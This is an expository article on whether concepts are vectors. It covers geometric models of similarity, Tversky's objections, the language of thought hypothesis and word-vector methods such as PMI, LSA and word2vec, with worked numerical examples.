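# Are concepts vectors? The case for and against geometric models of meaning in minds and language models

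## What the claim that concepts are vectors says

A concept is a mental representation that people use to classify things, draw inferences and think. Someone who has the concept of a bird can recognise a sparrow, expect it to fly off, and wonder whether dinosaurs had feathers. Cognitive scientists disagree about what form these representations take. One family of theories holds that a concept is a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers that one can picture as a point or an arrow in a space with one axis per number. The main rival, the language of thought hypothesis, holds that thinking operates on sentence-like representations with parts and a grammar. The dispute is decades older than today's language models, but these models have given researchers new material for it because they turn every text into vectors and use language fluently. *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, by the Berkeley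 psychologists Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues (2024), makes a broad recent case for the vector view.

### Measuring likeness between vectors

Suppose we describe an animal with two numbers, its size and its fierceness, each on a scale from 0 to 10. A cat gets (1, 2), a tiger (4, 8) and a horse (6, 2). Pythagoras's theorem gives the distance between two animals as the square root of the sum of their squared differences in size and fierceness.

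The dot product multiplies the matching numbers in two vectors and adds the results, so cat and tiger give 1×4 + 2×8 = 20. It depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions, so doubling every number in one vector doubles the dot product. Cosine similarity removes the effect of length by dividing the dot product by the product of the two lengths. The result depends only on the angle between the vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal), and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

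| Pair | Distance | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat and tiger | 6.7 | 20 | 1.00 |
| cat and horse | 5.0 | 10 | 0.71 |
| tiger and horse | 6.3 | 40 | 0.71 |

The cat is closest to the horse when measured by distance, but closest to the tiger when measured by cosine, because the cat's vector points in the same direction as the tiger's and is only shorter. A claim that two concepts are close together is therefore incomplete without the measure used.

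Models of meaning use hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and in spaces that large, two random vectors are nearly orthogonal. If each entry in two vectors of *d* numbers is set to +1 or −1 by a coin flip, their dot product is a sum of *d* terms, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The terms cancel on average, and the sum is typically about √*d* away from zero. Each vector has length √*d*, so dividing by both lengths gives a cosine of typical size 1/√*d*, which is 0.045 for 500 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000. *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) illustrates that in three dimensions, by contrast, the cosine of two random directions is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1.

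A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *d*. *High-Dimensional Vector Semantics* (2018) uses this property to store many random vectors in a single sum. Dimension also affects what counts as a high similarity. A cosine of 0.3 is unremarkable in three dimensions, but in 500 it is more than six standard deviations from the average for random vectors. This comparison assumes entries that average zero. The animal scores above don't meet that assumption because they are all positive, so no pair of them can have a negative cosine.

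### What a theory of concepts has to explain

Theorists have to account for a mixed set of facts from experiments and philosophical argument. Most of the examples below come from Piantadosi and colleagues or from the entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

- Categories have typical and less typical members. People accept "a robin is a bird" faster than "a goose is a bird", and they show such effects even for "even number", which has a strict definition.
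- Similarity comes in degrees, and people extend what they know about one thing to others according to how alike they are.
- Some concepts are relations. Causing takes two participants, and lightning is a cause only on the occasions when it fills that role.
- People can often give a definition in words (ravioli are small cases of pasta with a filling), although few everyday concepts have a definition that covers every case.
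- Explanatory theories can override appearance. Children say that an animal born a skunk is still a skunk after it has come to look and behave like a cat.
- People form ad hoc categories on the spot, such as things to sell at a garage sale, and these too have better and worse examples.
- Concepts compose. Anyone who has the concepts of friendliness and of crabs can think of a friendly crab without having met one.

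Theories built on definitions, on prototypes (summaries of typical properties), on remembered examples and on miniature theories each explained part of this list well. Most researchers now accept that people use several kinds of stored information, depending on the occasion. For that reason, the encyclopedia entry reserves the word "concept" for the representation that recurs from thought to thought, and calls the information stored with it a "conception". A vector that records how typical robins are looks like a model of a conception, while a mental symbol for BIRD looks like a concept in the narrow sense, so one theorist could defend the vector and another the symbol without contradicting each other. Piantadosi and colleagues, however, want vectors to serve as both concepts and conceptions.

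### Point, region, direction or pattern of activity

Researchers mean at least four different things when they call a concept a vector. For some, each concept is a point, and its neighbours are the concepts most like it. Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, applied this idea to individuals. They asked 125 participants for short personal definitions, turned each definition into a vector with a language model, and used the distance between two people's vectors for the same word to measure how differently they understand it.

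A point is an awkward model of a category that includes both robins and penguins, because a point has no extent. Other theorists therefore treat the concept as a region containing every position a bird could occupy, with typical birds near the middle and doubtful cases at the edge. One can derive such a region from a single prototype and a rule for how far from it a member can be, or from the positions of many remembered birds.

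On another reading, a concept is a direction. In vectors learned from text, the step from "apple" to "apples" is roughly the same as the step from "car" to "cars", so the plural corresponds to an arrow with no fixed location that can be added at any point. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, give a small example of how directions combine. If the vector for "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and the vector for "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), a network might represent "dogs jump" by their sum, (2.6, 1.5). Much research on the internals of language models assumes something like this.

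Finally, the vector may be a pattern of activity, with one number for the state of each neuron or artificial unit. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2021) defines a distributed representation as one in which each object involves many units and each unit helps represent many objects, so a single number means little by itself. This is the least demanding reading, because any state of any network is a pattern of activity, whatever the distances between such states.

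In all four cases, the relations between vectors matter more than their entries. Rotating the axes of a space changes the entries but preserves all distances and angles.

In a language model, the pattern of activity is a set of vectors. A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and looks up a starting vector, called an embedding, for each one. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from other tokens to each token's vector, using weights computed from the vectors themselves, and a further step transforms each vector separately. The vectors a layer computes are called its activations. Because context enters at every layer, "bank" has one vector after "river" and another after "savings", whereas older word embeddings gave each word a single fixed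 vector. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the network's connections to improve these predictions, without anyone specifying in advance what the vectors should stand for. It routinely uses trillions of tokens (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025, *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*).

### The language of thought

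The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the rival view its modern form in *The Language of Thought* (1975). He revived an idea that had flourished in late medieval philosophy and then, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, received little attention for several centuries. The language of thought is a mental language, distinct from English or any other spoken language. Like a logician's notation or a computer's machine code, it has simple symbols and rules for combining them into complex ones.

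Such a system differs from others in that its complex expressions have separable parts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on the hypothesis compares the phrase "a red dog" with a picture of a red dog. Deleting "red" from the phrase leaves "a dog", but in the picture the same patch carries both the colour and the shape. The arrangement of the parts also matters. "Louise called Abdel" and "Abdel called Louise" express different thoughts with the same parts, including the same symbol for Abdel. Simply adding the vectors for the three words would make the two thoughts identical. Fodor and his successors base much of their case on our ability to rearrange thoughts in this way and to form an apparently unlimited number of new ones.

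Many supporters of the hypothesis, Fodor included, accept that the mind also uses other formats, and the encyclopedia entry lists maps, images and vectors among the candidates. Finding vectors in the head would therefore not refute their view. They deny that vectors without grammatical structure could be enough for thought.

### Three strengths of the claim

The weakest version of the vector view is the encoding claim that vectors can represent concepts, which is close to trivial. If we replace each letter of a word with its place in the alphabet, "cat" becomes (3, 1, 20), "car" (3, 1, 18) and "dog" (4, 15, 7). Every word then has its own vector, and a program could attach any amount of knowledge to each. A computer that stores an encyclopedia holds all of it as a long list of numbers. Vectors are not special in this respect. Piantadosi and colleagues themselves point out that very simple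 systems, such as grids of cells that blink on and off by local rules, can reproduce any computation once someone finds a suitable translation (a technique they call Church encoding).

A stronger, geometric claim is that distances, angles and directions explain how concepts behave. The alphabet code fails here because it puts "cat" at a distance of 2 from "car" and 19 from "dog". The geometric claim can be tested, because a space built from one kind of evidence should predict evidence of another kind. Durstewitz and Buehler tested whether the vectors of a participant's own definitions could predict, without fitting any parameters, which things that participant would count as falling under a concept. The predictions were right 63 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the consistency of the data limited accuracy to about 89 per cent, so the geometry captured about a third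 of the possible improvement over guessing. Even a perfect score would have shown only that vectors computed from people's words predict their judgments, not what format the concepts have in their heads.

The strongest version, the replacement claim, is that vectors make symbols unnecessary. This does not follow from the other two claims, because the computer with the encyclopedia may be running an entirely symbolic program, and a mind could judge typicality by distance and then pass the result to a symbolic reasoner. In *The computational and the representational language-of-thought hypotheses*, Chalmers (2023) also separates two things that "symbols" can mean. One is structured representation, in which a part for Biden and a part for "president" combine into the thought that Biden is president. The other is computation over symbols, in which the smallest units that carry meaning are also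 the smallest units that the mind's procedures operate on. Chalmers accepts the first and rejects the second. He observes that in most neural networks the procedures operate on single units, which are too small to carry meaning themselves, but the resulting vectors can still combine systematically.

So establishing the replacement claim requires looking inside a working system. A network that handles language well might implement a symbolic system with its vectors or work without one, and Griffiths and colleagues expect something in between. McCoy and colleagues argue from their experiments that networks without built-in symbols acquire symbolic structure in training. If they are right, that would count against replacement even though every representation in the network is a vector.

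### The thesis of Piantadosi and colleagues

Piantadosi and colleagues propose that concepts as different as "accordion", "seven" and "items you'd take from your home in a fire" are points in a space of perhaps thousands or millions of dimensions. A vector has no meaning in isolation, but gets it from its distances and angles to other vectors and from how the mind uses it in computation.

Piantadosi and colleagues place their proposal at the level of algorithm and representation, one of three levels at which, according to the vision scientist David Marr, one can explain a mental process. This level concerns the procedures a system uses to solve a problem and the format of the information it works with. The computational level concerns the problem itself and what an ideal solution would look like, and the level of implementation concerns the physical machinery. The numbers in a concept's vector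 might be the firing rates of neurons, but the theory does not require it.

In their central picture, the mind keeps a single store of concept vectors for many tasks. Whether it is judging similarity, listing features, giving a definition or producing a sentence, it starts with the same vector but applies a different function, which projects the vector into a space suited to that task. Learning adjusts the stored vectors until they work well across all the tasks. This could help explain why people's similarity judgments change with their purpose, since the same vectors can give different orders of similarity. If a task projects the three animals onto size alone, the tiger (4) is closer to the horse (6) than to the cat (1). If it projects them onto fierceness alone, the cat and the horse are both at 2 and the tiger is at 8, so the horse is closer to the cat than to the tiger.

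Piantadosi and colleagues allow the projections to be nonlinear, and a sufficiently flexible function can turn almost any arrangement of points into any other. The geometry of the shared store explains behaviour only to the extent that the projections preserve it, so the geometric claim needs a limit on how much they can distort it. The proposal leaves that limit unsettled.

They do not claim that vectors replace symbols. They present vectors as a way to "unify meritorious aspects of previous proposals", including symbolic ones, and much of their optimism about composition rests on vector symbolic architectures, which store symbolic structures in high-dimensional vectors. They also need a reason to prefer vectors, since many other systems can encode anything. Their reason is that vectors are neurally plausible, because activity across many neurons looks like a vector, whereas a grid of blinking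 cells does not look like a brain. This is a fair reason, but it concerns how concepts are implemented, and the theory commits itself to very little at that level.

They acknowledge that no model in 2024 covered the whole range of human conceptual ability, and that the language models of the time still had trouble with causal reasoning, composition and analogy, sometimes failing an easy task and passing a slight variant of it. These failures are evidence about particular models, and such evidence dates quickly. A year later, Griffiths and colleagues judged the gap between networks and people in composition to be smaller than ever before. The biological gaps are harder to close. Nobody knows whether an entry in a concept's vector should correspond to a synapse, a neuron or a whole region, and the networks learn from far more data than a child does, by a method that many consider unrealistic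 for a brain.

Another difficulty is that many vector symbolic architectures give each symbol a random vector. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, which keeps the symbols from interfering with one another. But it also makes "robin" no closer to "penguin" than to "carburettor", so the similarities that made vectors attractive are lost. Piantadosi and colleagues suggest that separate projections for separate tasks might prevent interference while preserving similarity, but they leave the details to future work. They also list as an open question what evidence could distinguish vector-based models from their alternatives. If the claim were only that vectors can encode concepts, no evidence could distinguish them. The geometric claim is easier to test, and psychologists first tested it with judgments of similarity.

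## Similarity as distance in psychological space

### Turning judgments into a map

Psychologists cannot observe a concept's coordinates, so they infer them from judgments. Their standard tool is multidimensional scaling, which Roger Shepard pioneered for this purpose. A researcher collects a dissimilarity score for every pair of items, either by asking people directly or by counting how rarely they confuse the two. The researcher then picks a number of dimensions, and a program places the items at random as points in a space with that many dimensions. The program compares the distances between the points with the scores and shifts the points to reduce the mismatch, repeating this until no small shift helps. If a large mismatch remains, the researcher adds a dimension and runs the program again.

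Three items are enough to show why the number of dimensions matters. Suppose the difference scores are 3 for A and B, 4 for B and C, and 5 for A and C. On a line, the distance from A to C would have to be 7 or 1. In a plane, the points (0, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 4) fit the scores exactly. Many versions of the procedure use only the rank order of the scores, so pairs that people judge more different must be farther apart, but the distances don't have to match the scores.

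Piantadosi and colleagues cite the best-known result, a map of colours that Shepard's method recovers from similarity ratings collected by Gösta Ekman. The wavelengths of light lie on a line from violet to red, but people find violet and red fairly alike, so the map bends the line into a colour wheel. The circle was not built into the ratings or the program, and a good fit was not guaranteed. A flat map of 14 items, for example, has only 28 coordinates with which to reproduce the similarities of 91 pairs. With enough dimensions, scaling can fit almost any set of judgments, so a map is evidence for the geometric claim only if it has far fewer dimensions than items.

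### Generalization and remembered examples

A map should also predict behaviour other than the judgments behind it. In 1987 Shepard proposed a universal law of generalization, about how readily someone who has learned a fact about one item extends it to another. If *d* is the distance between the items, the willingness to generalize is roughly

*g*(*d*) = e^(−λ*d*)

Jones, Gruenenfelder and Recchia (2011), in *In Defense of Spatial Models of Lexical Semantics*, interpret λ as a person's sensitivity to differences between items. With λ = 0.5, each extra unit of distance multiplies the strength of generalization by 0.61. Using the earlier scores for size and fierceness, the formula predicts that someone who learns that cats carry a certain parasite will extend this to horses (distance 5.0) with strength 0.08 and to tigers (distance 6.7) with strength 0.03. Most people would surely extend it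 more strongly to tigers, which suggests that two dimensions are too few for animals.

The law is an empirical finding, because scaling by rank order allows any falling curve, and the one Shepard found was close to exponential. He explained it by supposing that the learner assumes the parasite affects every animal in some region around the cat, but doesn't know how large the region is. Animals close to the cat fall inside almost any such region, while distant animals fall inside only the largest. Averaging over the possible sizes gives a nearly exponential curve under a wide range of assumptions.

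Robert Nosofsky's exemplar model (1986) uses the same curve to explain classification. It assumes that people store the examples they have met as labelled points. Each dimension *k* has an attention weight *w*ₖ, and the weights add up to 1. In the version for dimensions that people can attend to separately, the distance between a new item *x* and a stored example *y* is

*d*(*x*, *y*) = Σ *w*ₖ |*x*ₖ − *y*ₖ|

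and the probability of putting *x* in category A is the summed similarity to A's examples, divided by the summed similarity to all examples:

*P*(A | *x*) = Σ(*y* in A) e^(−*c·d*(*x*, *y*)) / Σ(all *y*) e^(−*c·d*(*x*, *y*))

Here *c* plays the part of λ. Suppose a child knows one wild animal, the tiger, and two domestic ones, the cat and the horse, and meets a bull with size 6 and fierceness 7. With *c* = 1, the model gives these values:

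| Stored example | Label | Distance, equal weights | Similarity | Distance, 0.9 on size | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiger (4, 8) | wild | 1.5 | 0.223 | 1.9 | 0.150 |
| horse (6, 2) | domestic | 2.5 | 0.082 | 0.5 | 0.607 |
| cat (1, 2) | domestic | 5.0 | 0.007 | 5.0 | 0.007 |

With equal weights, the child calls the bull wild with probability 0.72. If the child attends mostly to size, the probability drops to 0.20, although no point has moved.

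A prototype model stores only one point per category, such as the average of its members. The average of the domestic animals is (3.5, 2), which resembles neither a cat nor a horse. With 0.9 of the weight on size, the prototype model gives the bull a 0.70 probability of being classified as wild, while the exemplar model gives 0.20. Experiments can therefore distinguish the two models, even though both are geometric.

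### Conceptual spaces and convex regions

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors built a general theory of concepts on this geometry. Bolt, Coecke and colleagues (2017) summarise it in *Interacting Conceptual Spaces I* before adding a grammar for combining concepts. The theory starts from quality dimensions such as weight, height, hue and brightness. Dimensions are integral if an item with a value on one must have a value on the other, as a colour with a hue must also have some brightness. Others, such as hue and height, are separable. A set of integral dimensions forms a domain, and a conceptual space links several domains.

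In this theory, a concept is a convex region, which means that if two points belong to it, so does every point on the straight line between them. For example, if two shades are red, every shade between them should also be red. Convexity would help learners fill in a category from a few scattered examples.

Prototypes could explain why the regions are convex. Suppose each category has one prototype and every point belongs to the category with the nearest prototype. If the cat (1, 2) and the horse (6, 2) are prototypes, the border between them is the line where size equals 3.5. With ordinary straight-line distance, the border between two prototypes is always a straight line, or a flat surface in more dimensions. Each category is what remains of the space after straight cuts, so it is always convex. Mathematicians call this division a Voronoi diagram.

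Under other assumptions, categories may not be convex. If some prototypes have a longer reach than others, the borders between categories curve, and the weighted distance in Nosofsky's formula can also produce regions that are not convex. The exemplar model does not imply convexity. In that model, domestic animals can form one region around the cat and another around the horse, with a wild animal between them.

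Bolt and colleagues support convexity with the intuition about shades of red. The best direct evidence also comes from colour, because colour scientists have worked out its dimensions without relying on how people name colours. Gerhard Jäger's 2010 analysis of the World Color Survey, which recorded colour naming in 110 mostly unwritten languages, found that colour categories were close to convex.

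Numbers fit convexity less well. *Features of Similarity* (Tversky, 1977) reproduces an analysis by Shepard and Phipps Arabie that extracted nine overlapping clusters from the similarities among the digits 0 to 9. Six clusters are unbroken runs, such as 6 to 9. The other three, which have gaps, are the odd numbers, the multiples of three, and the powers of two (2, 4 and 8), which had the greatest weight of the nine. Adding a dimension for oddness would make the odd numbers convex again, but with enough dimensions any grouping can be made convex. Ten items can be placed in nine dimensions so that every grouping of them is convex. Convexity can therefore be tested only where other evidence has already settled the dimensions, as it has for colour.

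### Tversky's objections

All these models treat dissimilarity as a distance, and a distance must meet three conditions. First, nothing is closer to an item than the item itself, and that smallest distance is the same for every item. Second, the distance from *a* to *b* equals the distance from *b* to *a*. Third, the direct distance from *a* to *c* is never greater than the distance by way of *b* (the triangle inequality). Tversky questioned all three. He called the first condition "somewhat problematic" because in some recognition experiments people identify an object as a different one more often than as itself.

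His strongest evidence concerns symmetry. He used 21 pairs of countries in which one was more prominent than the other. When 69 students chose between two wordings, 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Two other groups of 77 rated the pairs on a 20-point scale, with the order of each pair reversed between groups. On average, they rated the less prominent country as more similar to the prominent one than the other way round.

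The effect appears in errors as well as ratings. In an experiment run with Yoav Cohen, 32 people saw two letters in quick succession, one of which they knew in advance as the standard, and reported whether the two were the same. They wrongly answered "same" 17.1 per cent of the time when the standard contained the other letter, as E contains F, and 12.4 per cent of the time when the other letter contained the standard.

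To explain this, Tversky proposed the contrast model, in which people compare lists of features. If A and B are the feature sets of *a* and *b*, then

*S*(*a*, *b*) = θ·*f*(A ∩ B) − α·*f*(A − B) − β·*f*(B − A)

The first term covers the features the two items share, the second those that only *a* has, and the third those that only *b* has. The function *f* measures how prominent a set of features is. When people judge how similar *a* is to *b*, they focus on *a*, so α is larger than β. Suppose North Korea and China share 4 features, North Korea has 2 of its own, and China has 8 of its own because people know more about it. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the similarity of North Korea to China is 4 − 1.6 − 1.6 = 0.8, and the similarity of China to North Korea is 4 − 6.4 − 0.4 = −2.8.

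The model also predicted ordinary similarity ratings. Tversky asked 40 people to list the features of 12 vehicles and another 48 to rate the similarity of every pair. Counts of shared and distinctive features correlated with the ratings at 0.72, and at 0.87 once he accounted for how many people had mentioned each feature.

Tversky argued against the triangle inequality with an example instead of an experiment. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because it is nearby, and Cuba was similar to Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia were not similar at all. He conceded that such cases do not strictly refute the inequality, because ratings do not show whether one distance is greater than the sum of two others.

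Tversky's third objection is that similarity depends on what else is being considered. He asked which of three countries was most like Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Hungary and Poland, 49 per cent chose Sweden and 36 per cent Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, Sweden fell to 14 per cent and Hungary rose to 60. Part of this may be vote-splitting, since Norway took 26 per cent, probably mostly from Sweden. The two Nordic countries together still had only 40 per cent, less than Sweden alone had before, but in groups of 35 students the difference is about three people. Better evidence is that the effect also appeared when people ranked all the choices, where votes cannot split. Across 20 such sets, replacing the third country shifted the choices by an average of 9 percentage points.

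Judgements of similarity also depend on how the question is asked. When asked which pair of countries was more similar, 67 per cent of one group picked West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal, yet 70 per cent of another group picked the two Germanys as the more different pair. No single distance can produce both results, because a pair of points cannot be both closer together and further apart than another pair. Tversky proposed that people give shared features more weight when judging similarity than when judging difference, and that they knew many shared and distinctive features of the two Germanys.

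He did not conclude that distance is useless. He thought that symmetry holds in many settings and is a useful approximation in many others.

### How many items can share a nearest neighbour

In 1986 Tversky and J. Wesley Hutchinson added an objection that depends on the number of dimensions. Suppose "fruit" is the nearest neighbour of both "apple" and "plum". Then "apple" and "plum" are further from each other than either is from "fruit", so in the triangle formed by the three words, the angle at "fruit" is the largest and must be more than 60 degrees. Only five such angles fit around a point in a plane, so on a flat map "fruit" can be the nearest neighbour of at most five other words. In three dimensions the limit is 12. People might well find a category name closer to dozens of its members than those members are to each other, and a low-dimensional map cannot show this.

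In high-dimensional spaces, the limit no longer matters in practice. A 300-dimensional space has 600 directions along its axes, two per axis, and any two of them are at least 90 degrees apart. The number of directions that can all be more than 60 degrees from one another grows exponentially with the dimension.

A model with room for such hubs can still learn the wrong positions for words, as happened with latent semantic analysis, an early kind of word vector. Jones and colleagues built a network by linking words that people name as associates of each other, and a few words had a great many links. They then built a second network from the cosines between latent semantic analysis vectors in 700 dimensions. Its links were distributed differently, and a word's neighbours were much more often linked to each other, with a clustering score of 0.45 against 0.19 for the network based on people's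 associations.

### Word vectors on the same tests

Word vectors, which programs learn from the contexts of words in large bodies of text, predict human ratings of simple similarity well. Günther, Rinaldi and Marelli (2019), in *Vector-space models of semantic representation from a cognitive perspective*, report correlations of around 0.8, about as high as the agreement between raters.

In *Evaluating Vector-Space Models of Word Representation*, Nematzadeh, Meylan and Griffiths (2017) applied a harder test to two popular models, word2vec and GloVe. Griffiths and two different co-authors had devised the test in 2007 and found that latent semantic analysis failed it. The data come from an experiment in which about 6,000 people saw cue words from a list of 5,018 and wrote down the first word that came to mind. In more than 85 per cent of the associations, one direction was at least ten times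 as likely as the other.

Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot reproduce any of this. Nematzadeh and colleagues therefore also computed a conditional probability from the dot products of the vectors:

*P*(*w*₂ | *w*₁) = exp(*w*₂·*w*₁) / Σⱼ exp(*w*ⱼ·*w*₁)

The comparison was with a topic model, which describes each word by its probability under several hundred or more themes that a program finds in text. One measure was where a model ranked people's most common answer among 3,951 candidates. Another was the correlation between the model's asymmetries and people's across 7,096 pairs.

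| Model | Training text | Median rank of people's top answer | Correlation with people's asymmetries |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec (skip-gram version) | 8 million words | 26 | 0.01 |
| GloVe | 8 million words | 56 | 0.32 |
| topic model | 8 million words | 23 | 0.49 |
| word2vec (CBOW version) | 100 billion words | 13 | 0.20 |
| GloVe | 6 billion words | 11 | 0.48 |

GloVe needed several hundred times as much text to match the topic model on asymmetry, and word2vec did much worse than either. The comparison on the small collection is somewhat unfair to GloVe, because an error prevented Nematzadeh and colleagues from tuning GloVe's settings.

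The test of the triangle inequality used chains of words such as "asteroid", "belt" and "buckle". People strongly associate "asteroid" with "belt" and "belt" with "buckle", but hardly ever "asteroid" with "buckle". The topic model reproduced this pattern, and so did simple counts of which words occur near each other. In word2vec and GloVe, whenever the first two links were very strong, the third was never weak, even when conditional probability was the measure of association.

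This result doesn't follow from geometry alone. If two cosines are both 0.8, the angles are about 37 degrees each, and the third cosine must be at least 0.28. But if both are 0.71, the angles are about 45 degrees and the third cosine can be about zero. For example, if "asteroid" is (1, 0) and "buckle" is (0, 1), then "belt" can be (5, 5), which has a dot product of 5 with each of them, while their dot product with each other is zero. Training did not produce such an arrangement. Newer transformer models avoid part of the difficulty by giving "belt" a different vector in each context.

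Free association is also a doubtful measure of similarity. People who answer "buckle" to "belt" are naming something that goes with a belt, not something *like* one. Jones and colleagues add that two words can be similar even if nobody gave one as an answer to the other. When they repeated the analysis with only the 80,212 chains in which people had produced all three links, stronger first and second links went with a stronger third (correlation 0.42). But dropping every chain with a missing third link also drops the cases that looked like violations, so this result weakens the objection without refuting it.

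### Replies and their costs

Carol Krumhansl answered Tversky in 1978 by adding the crowding around each item to the distance:

*d*′(*x*, *y*) = *d*(*x*, *y*) + α·δ(*x*) + β·δ(*y*)

Here δ is the density of other items near a point. If α is larger than β, and China lies in a more crowded region than North Korea, the model predicts that North Korea is more similar to China than China is to North Korea. This explanation is testable because the density comes from the map, and it would fail if China's region turned out to be the emptier one.

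Jones and colleagues get a similar effect from the way people choose an answer. They calculate the probability of an answer by dividing its similarity to the cue by the summed similarity of the cue to all the competing words. In one set of word vectors, from a model called BEAGLE, "baby" was the 22nd most similar word to "stork", while "stork" was only the 9,279th most similar to "baby". Suppose their similarity is 0.3 and the competitors' similarities add up to 3 for "stork" and 30 for "baby". Then "stork" brings "baby" to mind with probability 0.1, but "baby" brings "stork" to mind with probability 0.01, even though the similarity is the same in both directions.

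They tested this rule on 38,740 lopsided pairs. With BEAGLE's vectors, it predicted the direction as well as a topic model did, but with latent semantic analysis it did no better than chance. The rule also produced a network of associations from BEAGLE's vectors that was much like the human one. The test of direction is weak, however, because choosing the more frequent word did equally well.

The formula also allows a harder test. If the underlying similarity is symmetric, the asymmetry between two words depends only on one number for each word. Suppose "baby" is ten times as likely an answer to "stork" as the reverse, and "child" is twice as likely an answer to "baby" as the reverse. Then "child" must be exactly twenty times as likely an answer to "stork" as the reverse. The same holds for the conditional probability that Nematzadeh and colleagues used. Neither paper reports this test, and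 a clear failure would count against the whole family of replies.

Attention weights can account for both context effects and the Jamaican example. Suppose the first coordinate is geography and the second is politics, with Jamaica at (0, 0), Cuba at (1, 10) and Russia at (10, 10). If people compare Jamaica and Cuba on geography alone, the distance is 1. If they compare Cuba and Russia on politics alone, it is 0. With equal weights, Jamaica and Russia are 10 apart, which is more than the other two distances combined. The triangle inequality holds for any fixed set of weights and fails only when the comparisons use different weights.

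A theorist who can choose new weights for every comparison can explain any result, so the choice of weights needs a constraint. Tversky's feature theory needs one too, because it lets the prominence of features change with context. His constraint is that features gain weight when they sort the items at hand into groups. When the set includes Poland, politics separates two communist countries from two others, and when Norway replaces Poland, region separates two Nordic countries from two in central Europe. Tversky checked these groupings with separate participants before predicting the similarities. The same rule can set the attention weights in a geometric theory, which then makes the same predictions.

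The task-specific projections of Piantadosi and colleagues go further because they can bend the space as well as stretch it. One projection for judging similarity and another for judging difference could explain the result for the two Germanys. That explanation would be useful only if projections fitted to judgments of some countries predicted the judgments of others.

The most direct reply is to keep the vectors and give up distance as the measure of similarity. Tversky's own model can be written this way. Give each country a vector with a 1 for every feature it has and a 0 for every feature it lacks. If all features count equally, the dot product of two vectors is the number of shared features, and the dot product of a vector with itself is the number of features it has. The contrast model becomes

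*S*(*a*, *b*) = θ(*a·b*) − α(*a·a* − *a·b*) − β(*b·b* − *a·b*)

In the earlier example, *a·b* is 4, North Korea's product with itself is 6 and China's is 12, which gives the same 0.8 and −2.8. So Tversky's experiments are evidence against treating similarity as distance, but not against the claim that vectors can represent concepts. The formula is testable because the difference between α and β comes from which item people focus on. If people are asked how similar two countries are *to each other*, the two weights should be equal and the asymmetry should disappear. An asymmetric formula picked only after seeing the asymmetries would not make this prediction.

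## Vectors learned from text

### From counts to short vectors

Multidimensional scaling needs a judgment for every pair of items, which limits it to small sets. Programs can compute vectors for hundreds of thousands of words from text alone. They rely on the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. A context can be a whole document or the few words on either side of a word.

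In the simplest case, a word's vector is its row in a table of counts. Günther and colleagues give an example in which "physician" occurs 4, 5 and 3 times near "patient", "hospital" and "medicine", and "doctor" occurs 10, 10 and 7 times near the same words. "Physician" and "doctor" never occur near each other, yet the cosine between their rows is 0.995. So two words can have similar vectors without ever appearing together, as long as they appear near the same words.

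Raw counts give too much weight to common words. "Dog" occurs near "the" more often than near "bark", but "bark" is the more informative neighbour. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often a word and a context occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(*w*, *c*) = log [ *P*(*w*, *c*) / (*P*(*w*) · *P*(*c*)) ]

The following table uses invented counts, with the PMI (in natural logarithms) in brackets.

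| | the | fur | paws | road | wheels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 8 (0) | 3 (0.41) | 3 (0.41) | 1 (−0.69) | 1 (−0.69) |
| car | 8 (0) | 1 (−0.69) | 1 (−0.69) | 3 (0.41) | 3 (0.41) |

"Cat" appears in 16 of the 32 pairs and "fur" in 4, so we would expect them to occur together 16 × 4 / 32 = 2 times by chance. They occur together 3 times, which gives a PMI of log(3/2) = 0.41. "The" occurs near each word exactly as often as expected by chance, so its PMI is 0. The cosine between "cat" and "car" is 0.90 with raw counts, mostly because both occur near "the", and −0.87 with PMI.

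A real table has a column for every context, so its rows are long, and the next step is to shorten them. Factorization finds a short vector for each word and each context so that their dot products are as close as possible to the table's entries. With one number per vector, the best solution for the example table gives the words "cat" and "car" the values 1 and −1. It gives the contexts "fur" and "paws" 0.55, "road" and "wheels" −0.55, and "the" 0. The product for "cat" and "fur" is then 0.55 instead of 0.41, and for "cat" and "road" it is −0.55 instead of −0.69. Two numbers per vector would reproduce the table exactly.

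Shortening the vectors loses detail, but it also fills gaps. Suppose "ferret" is so rare that it appears near "fur" in the text but never near "paws". Its occurrences near "fur" give it a positive number, and the model predicts from that number that "ferret" goes with "paws" too.

Latent semantic analysis, which Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais introduced to psychology in 1997, starts with a table of how often each word occurs in each document, with one row per word. It weights the counts, then shortens the rows with singular value decomposition, a standard method that finds the closest approximation to the table for any chosen number of dimensions.

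Word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013, learns vectors from text without building a table. In its skip-gram version, the program goes through a text and pairs each word with each of its neighbours, called contexts. For each of these real pairs, it makes *k* false pairs by choosing contexts at random. Each word has two vectors, *w* for when it is the main word in a pair and *c* for when it is the context. The program estimates the probability that a pair is real as 1/(1 + e^(−*w·c*)), and adjusts the vectors to raise this estimate for real pairs and lower it for false ones.

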